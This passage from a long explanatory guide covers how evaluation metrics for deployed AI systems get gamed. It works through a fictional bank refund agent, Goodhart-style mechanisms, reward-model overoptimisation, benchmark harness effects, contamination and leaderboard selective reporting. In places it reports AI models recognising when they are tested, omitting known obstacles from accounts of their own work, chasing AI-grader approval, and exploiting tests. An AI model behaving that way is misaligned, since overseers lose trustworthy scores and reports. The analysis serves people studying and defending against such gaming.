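# How to choose evaluation targets for deployed AI systems that resist gaming

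## What is an evaluation target, and what counts as gaming it?

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems judge them largely by scores. A developer tests a new language model on sets of questions and publishes the results, a company compares those results before it signs a contract, and a safety team may hold back a release until a system passes. The basis for such a judgment is an evaluation target, which consists of a quality that matters, the tasks that stand in for that quality, a metric and a scoring rule that turn behaviour into a number, and the decision that depends on the number. Once money, release or reputation depends on the number, people can raise it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Social scientists described this problem in police departments, schools and central banks half a century ago. AI adds a complication, because the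 system being tested can itself affect its score.

The thing being evaluated is usually a deployed system, meaning the whole product in use, including the model, its prompts, tools and safeguards, and the human procedures around it. Two products that run on the same model can behave quite differently, for instance because only one can look up a customer's account.

### The parts of an evaluation target

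Suppose a bank lets its customers write to an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through software as well as producing text. A vendor builds the agent on a model from one of the large AI developers. The agent answers questions about fees and payments, and it can refund charges of up to $200 by itself. Larger claims go to staff. The bank and its figures are fictional.

The bank's goal, the outcome it cares about, is that customers with valid claims get their money back quickly, other customers get a correct explanation, and false claims cost the bank little. The bank cannot observe most of this directly, because the truth about a disputed charge often comes out weeks later or never. So it needs a metric, a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. The metric will be a proxy, which means it stands in for the goal because it is easier to observe.

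Suppose the bank chooses this target. The quality being measured is whether the agent handles refund requests correctly under the bank's policy. The tasks are 500 past requests, which testers replay with simulated customers. The metric gives one point when the agent pays exactly what an experienced reviewer would have paid, and zero otherwise. The agent goes live if it scores 90% or more.

How the points are averaged can decide whether the agent goes live. Suppose 450 of the 500 requests concern simple fees and the other 50 concern payments that the customer denies having made. The agent gets 441 of the fee requests right (98%) and 20 of the disputed payments (40%). A plain average over all requests gives 461 out of 500, or 92.2%, and the agent goes live. Averaging the two group rates gives 69% for the same answers, and the agent does not go live.

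Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The bank's test could have low validity even before anyone tries to game it, because past requests may include few customers who lie, and the metric ignores a false statement about the law as long as the refund is right. The test also has basis risk, a term from finance and insurance for the risk that an index moves differently from the loss it is meant to represent. If a few large frauds cause most of the bank's losses, the score can rise in the same quarter as the losses. A guardrail metric, which must not get worse while the bank improves another metric, offers partial protection. The bank could use the rate of upheld complaints for this.

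The bank's 500 requests are a tailored measure, designed for one deployment around the bank's own tasks, users and possible losses. A public benchmark is a publicly available, standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare many systems. If the bank keeps its requests from the vendor and the model's developer, they are also a private test.

### Who uses a score, and who can move it

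A score that works well for one purpose may work badly for another. Someone comparing models needs to test them all under the same conditions, while a buyer cares more about whether the tasks resemble their own work. Someone deciding whether to release a system needs to know about rare, serious failures, which an average hides. A score that determines a vendor's pay has to remain meaningful even though the vendor has a constant incentive to raise it. A score used to monitor a live system has to stay comparable over months as the customers change. The bank's 500 requests might be a good way to choose once between vendors who have never seen them, but a poor basis for a monthly bonus.

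Bonuses also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care or slant reports when someone else bears the consequences. The vendor faces it here because it collects the bonus while the bank pays for the wrong refunds.

The model's developer can influence a score by how it trains the model and which results it publishes. The vendor and the bank, which operates the agent, control the agent's prompts and tools and decide which requests reach it. Once the bank measures live use, customers can influence the score too. They can learn which phrases produce a refund, and they may give the agent five stars for a refund it should not have paid.

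The AI system itself may also game an evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document of test results that accompanies a release, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous version, meaning signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card also reports that the model more often left out known obstacles when describing its work. A system that recognises tests may behave differently in them, and an evaluator who relies on an agent's account of its own work is relying on the system being evaluated. Neither finding proves that the model shifted a particular score.

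### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Three writers gave the general problem its usual formulations. People often treat them as interchangeable, though the claims differ.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Central banks had found steady statistical relations between certain measures of the money supply and the wider economy, and they began to use them to guide policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart stated that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", an idea that Goodhart (2006) later applied to inflation in the euro area. His retrospective account, *Goodhart's Law* (2018), calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line, but the observation behind it was serious. A governor of the Bank of Canada reportedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." The oil shock and the property crash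 of 1973–74 could explain some of the loss of predictive power, but the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures that authorities had chosen as targets.

Later research gave the point some support. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes Andersen's 1985 work on several developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure of money had a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted measures did. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the untargeted measures went through the same upheavals. It is still imperfect because authorities did not choose their targets at random.

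The psychologist Donald Campbell claimed in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, show both effects. Under pressure to raise the rate, some officers corrupted the indicator by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once they had a culprit. Plea bargaining also distorted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, which in many cases he probably had not committed.

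Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. He also named indicators that had held up fairly well in use, such as the US cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers to study why. His law is a matter of degree, so an indicator's design can make it more or less resistant to gaming.

The most commonly quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the spread of audit in British universities and credits the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes between them.

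The three claims lead to different predictions for the bank. If Goodhart is right, the bank should expect the past correlation between test scores and good customer outcomes to weaken once the vendor works towards the score, even if everyone is honest. If Campbell is right, the service itself may get worse. Strathern's example suggests that every vendor will eventually score 95% and the test will no longer help the bank choose. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer be used to distinguish the best systems. Strathern's wording is the most memorable of the three but also the least careful, because a measure that becomes a target may lose only some of its value.

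### How a score can rise

Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. The definition covers honest vendors too, because the bank loses the same money either way and intent is hard to establish, especially in an AI system. Intent matters more when deciding whom to blame and what to do next.

Honest improvement serves the goal as well as raising the score. If the vendor gives the agent a clearer version of the fee rules, new customers benefit and the test score rises. To check whether a gain is honest, the bank can have independent reviewers grade fresh conversations on the same scale. In most real cases, honest improvement explains only part of the gain. Suppose the test score climbs from 80% to 92% while the reviewers' figure, which is the best available estimate of the goal, goes from 78% to 82%. The reviewers' 4-point rise leaves 8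 points of the test's 12-point gain unexplained.

Overfitting is often that explanation. The vendor changes the agent's instructions, runs the 500 requests, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats this fifty times. Some of the changes it keeps will help only with those 500 requests. The vendor hasn't cheated and may sincerely believe in the result. The obvious remedy is to compare the score with results on tasks not used in the tuning. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, tracks the gap between results on its public tasks and on its unpublished ones.

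Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, so the model can recall what it should have worked out. This can happen by accident, since developers train on huge collections of text from the web. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this is one reason ARC Prize reports record scores only on its non-public task sets. ARC Prize acknowledges that some of these tasks may still leak over time, because it has to send them through outside companies' systems to test those companies' models.

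Campbell described a case in Texarkana that comes close to deliberate contamination. Contractors gave extra lessons to struggling pupils, and the contractors' pay depended on gains in test scores. They taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. The argument has some force as a reading of the contract, though most people found this scandalous. A vendor could make the same argument if its agreement with a bank specified only "90% on the refund test".

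Selective reporting changes what others see of a system without changing the system itself. A vendor may try ten configurations and publish the best, or mention only the benchmarks on which its product leads. Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, especially the published outcomes. Choosing which cases to handle has a similar effect. When employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest clients. The bank's agent could likewise pass every awkward request to a human, and its success rate on the rest would look excellent.

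Finally, a system or its makers can exploit the scoring rule by satisfying it as written without serving its purpose. Soviet nail factories with targets set by weight made their largest nails, and those with targets set by number made their smallest. If the bank counted conversations that end without a complaint, an agent could score very well by refunding everyone. Rules that rely on an AI grader have a similar weakness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from November 2026, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one experienced reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the right behavior to look for.

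### One model, two scores

A score can also jump because of the harness, the software around a model during a test: its tools, prompts, time limits and scoring code. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, is an unusually clear example. A model has to explore each game, work out the aim and reach it, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

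In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that its own products use both settings. ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

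Both sides had a point, and ARC Prize now publishes two results with separate labels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter adds memory features designed by the model's maker. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted. The 100% run cost about $4,100, compared with about $24,200 for the 70.3% run.

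Whether the 100% counts as gaming depends on the goal. For someone who wants to compare models under the same minimal conditions, 70.3% is the relevant figure. A company that will use the memory features anyway has more reason to look at the 100%. Scores become misleading when they are quoted without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.9% to proclaim the era of artificial general intelligence, when ARC Prize had already said that a full score would not prove this. Comparing that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would mix two harnesses. On the standard harness, there was still a remarkable rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

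The harness also changes the measured gap between models. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 15.4 points on the standard harness and by 1.8 points with the adapter. ARC Prize scores a single run, so the 1.8-point gap could easily be chance. A buyer who saw only the adapter results might reasonably choose Sol, which is cheaper, but might not if they had seen only the standard results.

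The bank's agent will run in a different harness from either of these. Its vendor will add a refund tool, a spending limit, some form of memory and a rule for calling in staff, each of which can affect how the agent handles a request. On ARC-AGI-3, switching GPT-6 Astra from the standard harness to the adapter added 37.2 points, compared with 7.6 points for replacing it with its successor on the standard harness. The bank therefore has to test the agent as customers will use it and record the settings with the score.

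## Why does optimising a metric pull it away from the goal?

Even if the bank has settled on a harness and tests the agent exactly as customers will use it, the score can still drift away from the goal once somebody optimises it. Optimising here means anything that favours high scores, such as picking the best of several versions, training a model on the score, or basing a vendor's pay on it. Some of the reasons for the drift are statistical and would apply even if everyone were honest, while others come from what people do when they know how the bank will judge them.

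### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It describes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart arises largely from luck, and overfitting to the bank's 500 requests is one case of it. If the vendor tries 100 versions of the agent's instructions, the top-scoring version is probably good but also lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height is only imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest players may not be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric.

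In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The bank's records may show that customers whose cases closed in ten minutes were happier than those who waited an hour. The vendor then cuts the time to five seconds, and at that speed the agent no longer checks the account. Sometimes the assumed relationship was always too simple, which only shows at the extreme, and sometimes the relationship really changes, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure.

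The causal variant arises when a metric is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it. Bank staff tend to send a follow-up message after cases they have handled carefully, so customers who get one complain less. If the bank turns follow-ups into a metric, the vendor can make the agent send one every time, leaving customers no better off. This can happen even if the bank read its past data correctly, because the intervention breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to building so many windmills that they change the wind speeds the plan relied on.

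In the adversarial variant, someone influences the metric to serve their own aims. If the bank pays a bonus for a low rate of upheld complaints, the vendor may put the complaint form three menus deep. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The bank can respond by changing or hiding its measures, which turns evaluation into a game between the two sides.

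Several of these mechanisms often operate at once, and a check that catches one may miss another. For example, testing on new requests reveals the part of a score that was due to luck, but the pointless follow-up messages will score as well on the new requests as they did on the old ones.

### The lucky winner

The regressional case can be calculated with a simple model. Suppose each version of the agent has a true quality G and the test adds an error E, so the metric is M = G + E. Assume that G and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). M then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best score among 100 versions averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.

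For normal distributions, the expected quality of a version that scores m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)),

which here is m/2. The winner's true quality averages about 1.77, and the other half of its score is luck. Had the bank been able to observe quality directly, it would have picked a version averaging 2.51.

The bank has still chosen well, since a randomly chosen version would average 0, but it would be wrong to expect 3.55. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this variant seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In this example, the correction is to halve every score, which makes the bank's expectation accurate but doesn't change which version wins. To choose better, the bank needs a less noisy test. Cutting the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.5 raises the winner's average quality to 2.24. Testing 1,000 versions with the old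 test would raise it only slightly more, to 2.29.

Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality. Across all versions the correlation is 0.71, but among the top 1% of scores it is only about 0.30, because those scores lie close together while luck still varies widely. So Goodhart's "regularity" can largely collapse while the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this outcome benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, and prove that it also occurs when normally distributed goal and error are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

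### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one version in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring code that adds 20 points, whatever its quality, and that the remaining errors stay as before.

| Versions tested | Winner's average score, no fault | Winner's average quality, no fault | Winner's average quality, rare fault |
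|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

With the fault present, the bank does best by testing a little over 100 versions. Beyond that, a larger search mostly raises the chance of finding a version with the fault. Results recover slightly at 10,000 because about ten versions then have the fault, and the test picks a fairly good one among them.

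No such recovery occurs if the errors have no largest size. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed a score that adds an independent error to true utility. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields candidates with only average utility. If the error is light-tailed enough and utility has no upper limit, expected utility instead rises without limit as the required score rises.

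Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence. If some answers mistakenly receive a reward of 1,000,000, a model that produces one of them once in 100,000 replies gains 10 points on average. It behaves normally the rest of the time, so the penalty stays small.

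To test whether real reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They looked at the rewards for tens of thousands of sampled texts and searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Most results looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but rewards are only indirect evidence about errors, and the researchers think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

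Optimising a metric can do more harm when its error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found that a sufficiently heavy-tailed error can make score and goal negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi then constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, as they do when customers give five-star ratings for undeserved refunds. In this case, optimising the metric drives the goal towards its minimum, and for one setting of their formula, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster here when the error has a lighter tail. An evaluator therefore needs to know when errors occur as well as how large they get.

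### A metric that leaves something out

A metric can also mislead without any error at all. Suppose the vendor has one unit of effort to divide between quality, meaning correct refunds, and safety, meaning the protection of customers' accounts. The bank's goal is

√quality + √safety,

so the first bit of effort on either one helps more than the last. An even split gives √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. If the metric counts only quality, the vendor puts everything there and the goal comes to √1 + √0 = 1.00.

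If all the effort starts on safety, the goal is 1.00. Shifting effort to quality at first raises both the metric and the goal, until the goal peaks at 1.41 when effort is split evenly. Someone who saw only this half of the process would conclude that the metric was excellent. Beyond the even split, the metric keeps rising while the goal falls. The trade-off is worst for the last hundredth of effort, which raises the quality term from 0.995 to 1.00 but lowers the goal from about 1.09 to 1.00.

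Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what this means for pay. They opened with a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the tested skills. In the model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and giving more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others. A bonus therefore affects where workers direct their effort as well as how hard they work, and a strong bonus for a measurable task draws effort away from an unmeasurable one.

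In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a builder for a remodel. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without the latter. The best contract of the type they study pays a fixed wage with no bonus for timeliness, even if the builder does not mind financial risk, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all effort into finishing on time. By the same reasoning, the bank should hesitate to pay for refund accuracy if account security is vital and the bank cannot measure it.

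The result assumes that people will do some decent work without a bonus. A vendor's staff may well do so, but the assumption is less reliable when developers use the score to train a model, because training favours whatever raises the score. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model, rewarding the measured task can help both tasks if work on one makes the other easier. Where tasks compete, they suggest giving the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another. The bank might pay one vendor by results for simple fee refunds and have a separate team on fixed pay handle disputed payments.

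*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures with two parameters. Risk is how uncertain the measured result is, and distortion is how far the measure directs effort away from what the employer values. In a simple model of this type, distortion is the angle between two arrows, one for the mix of tasks the bank values and the other for the mix the metric rewards. If the bank values quality and safety equally and the metric counts only quality, the angle is 45 degrees. Its squared cosine is 0.5, so even the best bonus based on this metric secures only half of the possible gain. Replaying 5,000 requests instead of 500 would reduce the risk but leave the angle at 45 degrees.

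The harm in the fictional bank example is limited because effort on safety cannot fall below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an AI system that optimises some of the attributes people care about while limited resources force trade-offs with the rest. If the optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. The paper also identifies when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited harm. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

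"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, true utility eventually fell below its starting point. The model assumes an optimiser that never stops, so the result is a warning about where continued optimisation leads rather than a forecast for a particular product.

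### Overoptimisation of reward models

Experiments show the same rise and fall as these examples. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by preference, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

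They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The researchers measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two curves fitted the gold score R, with constants α and β that depend on the proxy:

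- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). According to the formula, it falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning the gold score declined less under heavy optimisation. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, though its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

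Gao and colleagues linked the curves to the four variants. Regressional Goodhart can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, as in the calculation with 100 versions, but if the errors are normally distributed, it cannot explain why the gold score later falls. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the language model starts to produce answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. Today's AI agents can exploit a test on purpose, so the 2022 curves may not apply to them.

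Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

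They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is now the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so increasing only the larger one, whether by collecting more comparisons or by allowing more optimisation, doesn't help. Even when the number of comparisons is the limit, adding more helps only modestly. By the simplest version of the formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the achievable gain by about 9%.

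The evidence for that exact shape is weaker than for the general pattern. With the smallest proxy, the square-root-logarithmic curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. A straight line explained only 57.1%. The fit was slightly worse when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. As in the 2022 experiment, no people judged the answers, so neither experiment covers the further gap between what a judge prefers and what a user needs.

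The goal may not rise even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes legal reasoning models trained with a proxy reward for surface features of their writing. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The models changed every feature in the rewarded direction until they reached the length limit. The bank would see the same pattern if it scored explanations by their length and professional tone. No amount of optimisation is safe with a proxy this poor, because the goal never rises.

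### When optimising a proxy stays harmless

When a metric's errors are light-tailed and independent, choosing options with higher scores still improves results on the goal, although by less than the difference in scores. The bank can therefore safely use a noisy test to choose once among a few honest vendors, provided the test covers what matters.

An incomplete proxy can also be safe under restrictions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the proxy values the others correctly. People can also let the system take small steps and revise the proxy as they go, always including the attributes for which a small change currently matters most. This works only if the system does not waste resources and people can react before it has moved too far. In their model, combining both methods leads to the best possible outcome.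 In practice, it is hard to keep a long and partly unknown list of attributes constant.

The optimiser's capability also matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that in their model a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. A metric that worked for last year's model may therefore fail with a stronger one, even if nobody has changed the test. Neither theorem gives a bank the safe capability level for its own agent.

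An evaluator can limit optimisation pressure directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect reward must reduce performance. It proposes tuning the strength of selection, which worked significantly better than ordinary best-of-n sampling in its experiments. The bank could similarly plot independent reviewers' grades against the number of versions tried and stop when the grades level off.

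### Properties that slow the divergence

A good metric has errors that are small compared with the real differences between candidates. Meeting that standard gets harder as a product matures and its versions become more alike. If the standard deviation of the true quality of the vendor's versions falls from 1 to 0.5 and the test stays as noisy, only a fifth of the winner's score reflects quality. The top scorer of 100 versions then has a true quality of about 0.56, compared with 1.77 before. A test that was good enough to choose between vendors may therefore be too noisy to choose between the final versions of one agent.

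Limiting how much a single case can add to the score also helps. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic result, and the bank's rule of one point per request sets such a bound. But the rule also increases basis risk, because it counts a missed $5,000 fraud the same as a wrong $5 fee. The bank therefore needs a separate measure of rare large losses.

When a metric omits something that competes for the same effort, coverage matters more than precision. The bank should include in the metric whatever would do the most harm if it got slightly worse, and put guardrail metrics on the rest. It should also prefer measures that are hard to raise without achieving the goal. For example, a reviewer's finding that the customer received the right amount is harder to game than a count of follow-up messages.

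Finally, the bank should be able to renew the metric as the agent changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the same total optimisation into k stages and training a new reward model on fresh judgements at each stage. If their curve holds at every stage, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. Renewal helps with the extremal part, because the new judgements cover the kinds of answer the agent has started to give, but it does nothing about the luck in the regressional case.

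## How do public benchmarks lose their value?

A public benchmark is harder to renew than a bank's own 500 requests, because much of its appeal is that many developers run the same tasks for years. Over that time, developers can adapt their models to the tasks, whether or not they mean to, so a buyer who compares published scores is partly comparing how well each model has been adapted to the benchmark. Some benchmarks also contain tasks that never worked properly, a problem unrelated to incentives.

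### Leaked questions and answers

If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without recalling answers, and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the tasks, it scores about 64%. Recall helps only with tasks the model would otherwise fail, so the gain is a tenth of the remaining 40%. That is enough to rank it above an equally capable model that has memorised no answers. Exposure to test material is not rare. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had encountered about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

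Developers usually check for contamination by searching their training data for text that matches the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of the shortcuts AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, cites earlier evidence that this search is not enough. The search misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets that others derived from the benchmark.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The developers looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. They left reference answers and private scoring criteria out of the comparison, so the check could miss a training task that gave away an answer without resembling the question.

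Only people with access to the training data can run a check like this. Even a perfect check would not remove the advantage a model can get from training on many similar tasks that aren't in the test.

### Practice for the type of task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines how developers prepare models for benchmarks, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data or choosing data sources by their effect on benchmark scores. The paper does not treat such preparation as cheating, but shows that it can badly distort comparisons.

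They tested 56 base models, which had not yet gone through the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, around the time that technical reports started to mention such practices, and fitted each benchmark's accuracy A to

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the computing power used in training, c marks the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

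The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths examples, and tested them again. The newer models' lead almost disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced a lead of roughly the same size by taking two copies of each older model and giving the practice to only one.

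Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether newer models had simply memorised MMLU by using two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators normally score these by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. The lead on MMLU also vanished once they removed the list of options. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple choice without gaining much knowledge. This explains the average gap well, but it doesn't rule out contamination in any particular model.

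Giving every model the same practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Rankings can remain more reliable than scores when a benchmark is heavily used, but uneven preparation of this kind clearly distorts them.

Training the bank's model on thousands of refund requests is a real improvement if customers get better decisions. Training it to answer multiple-choice questions does little for customers who write in full sentences.

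Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for AI is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. This works for models that the evaluator can train further. A bank usually cannot do that with a commercial model, and suitable practice data may be expensive or unavailable.

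### Choosing which variant to submit

The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where π is a model's strength. On the usual rating scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decided votes.

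*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of their models and could withdraw the results they did not like. In March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 anonymous versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the leaderboard for images. The researchers could not see these versions' final scores, so the counts show how much opportunity Meta had to choose, but not how much it gained.

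The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* do not establish the size of the gain either. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points for 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena fairly objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed.

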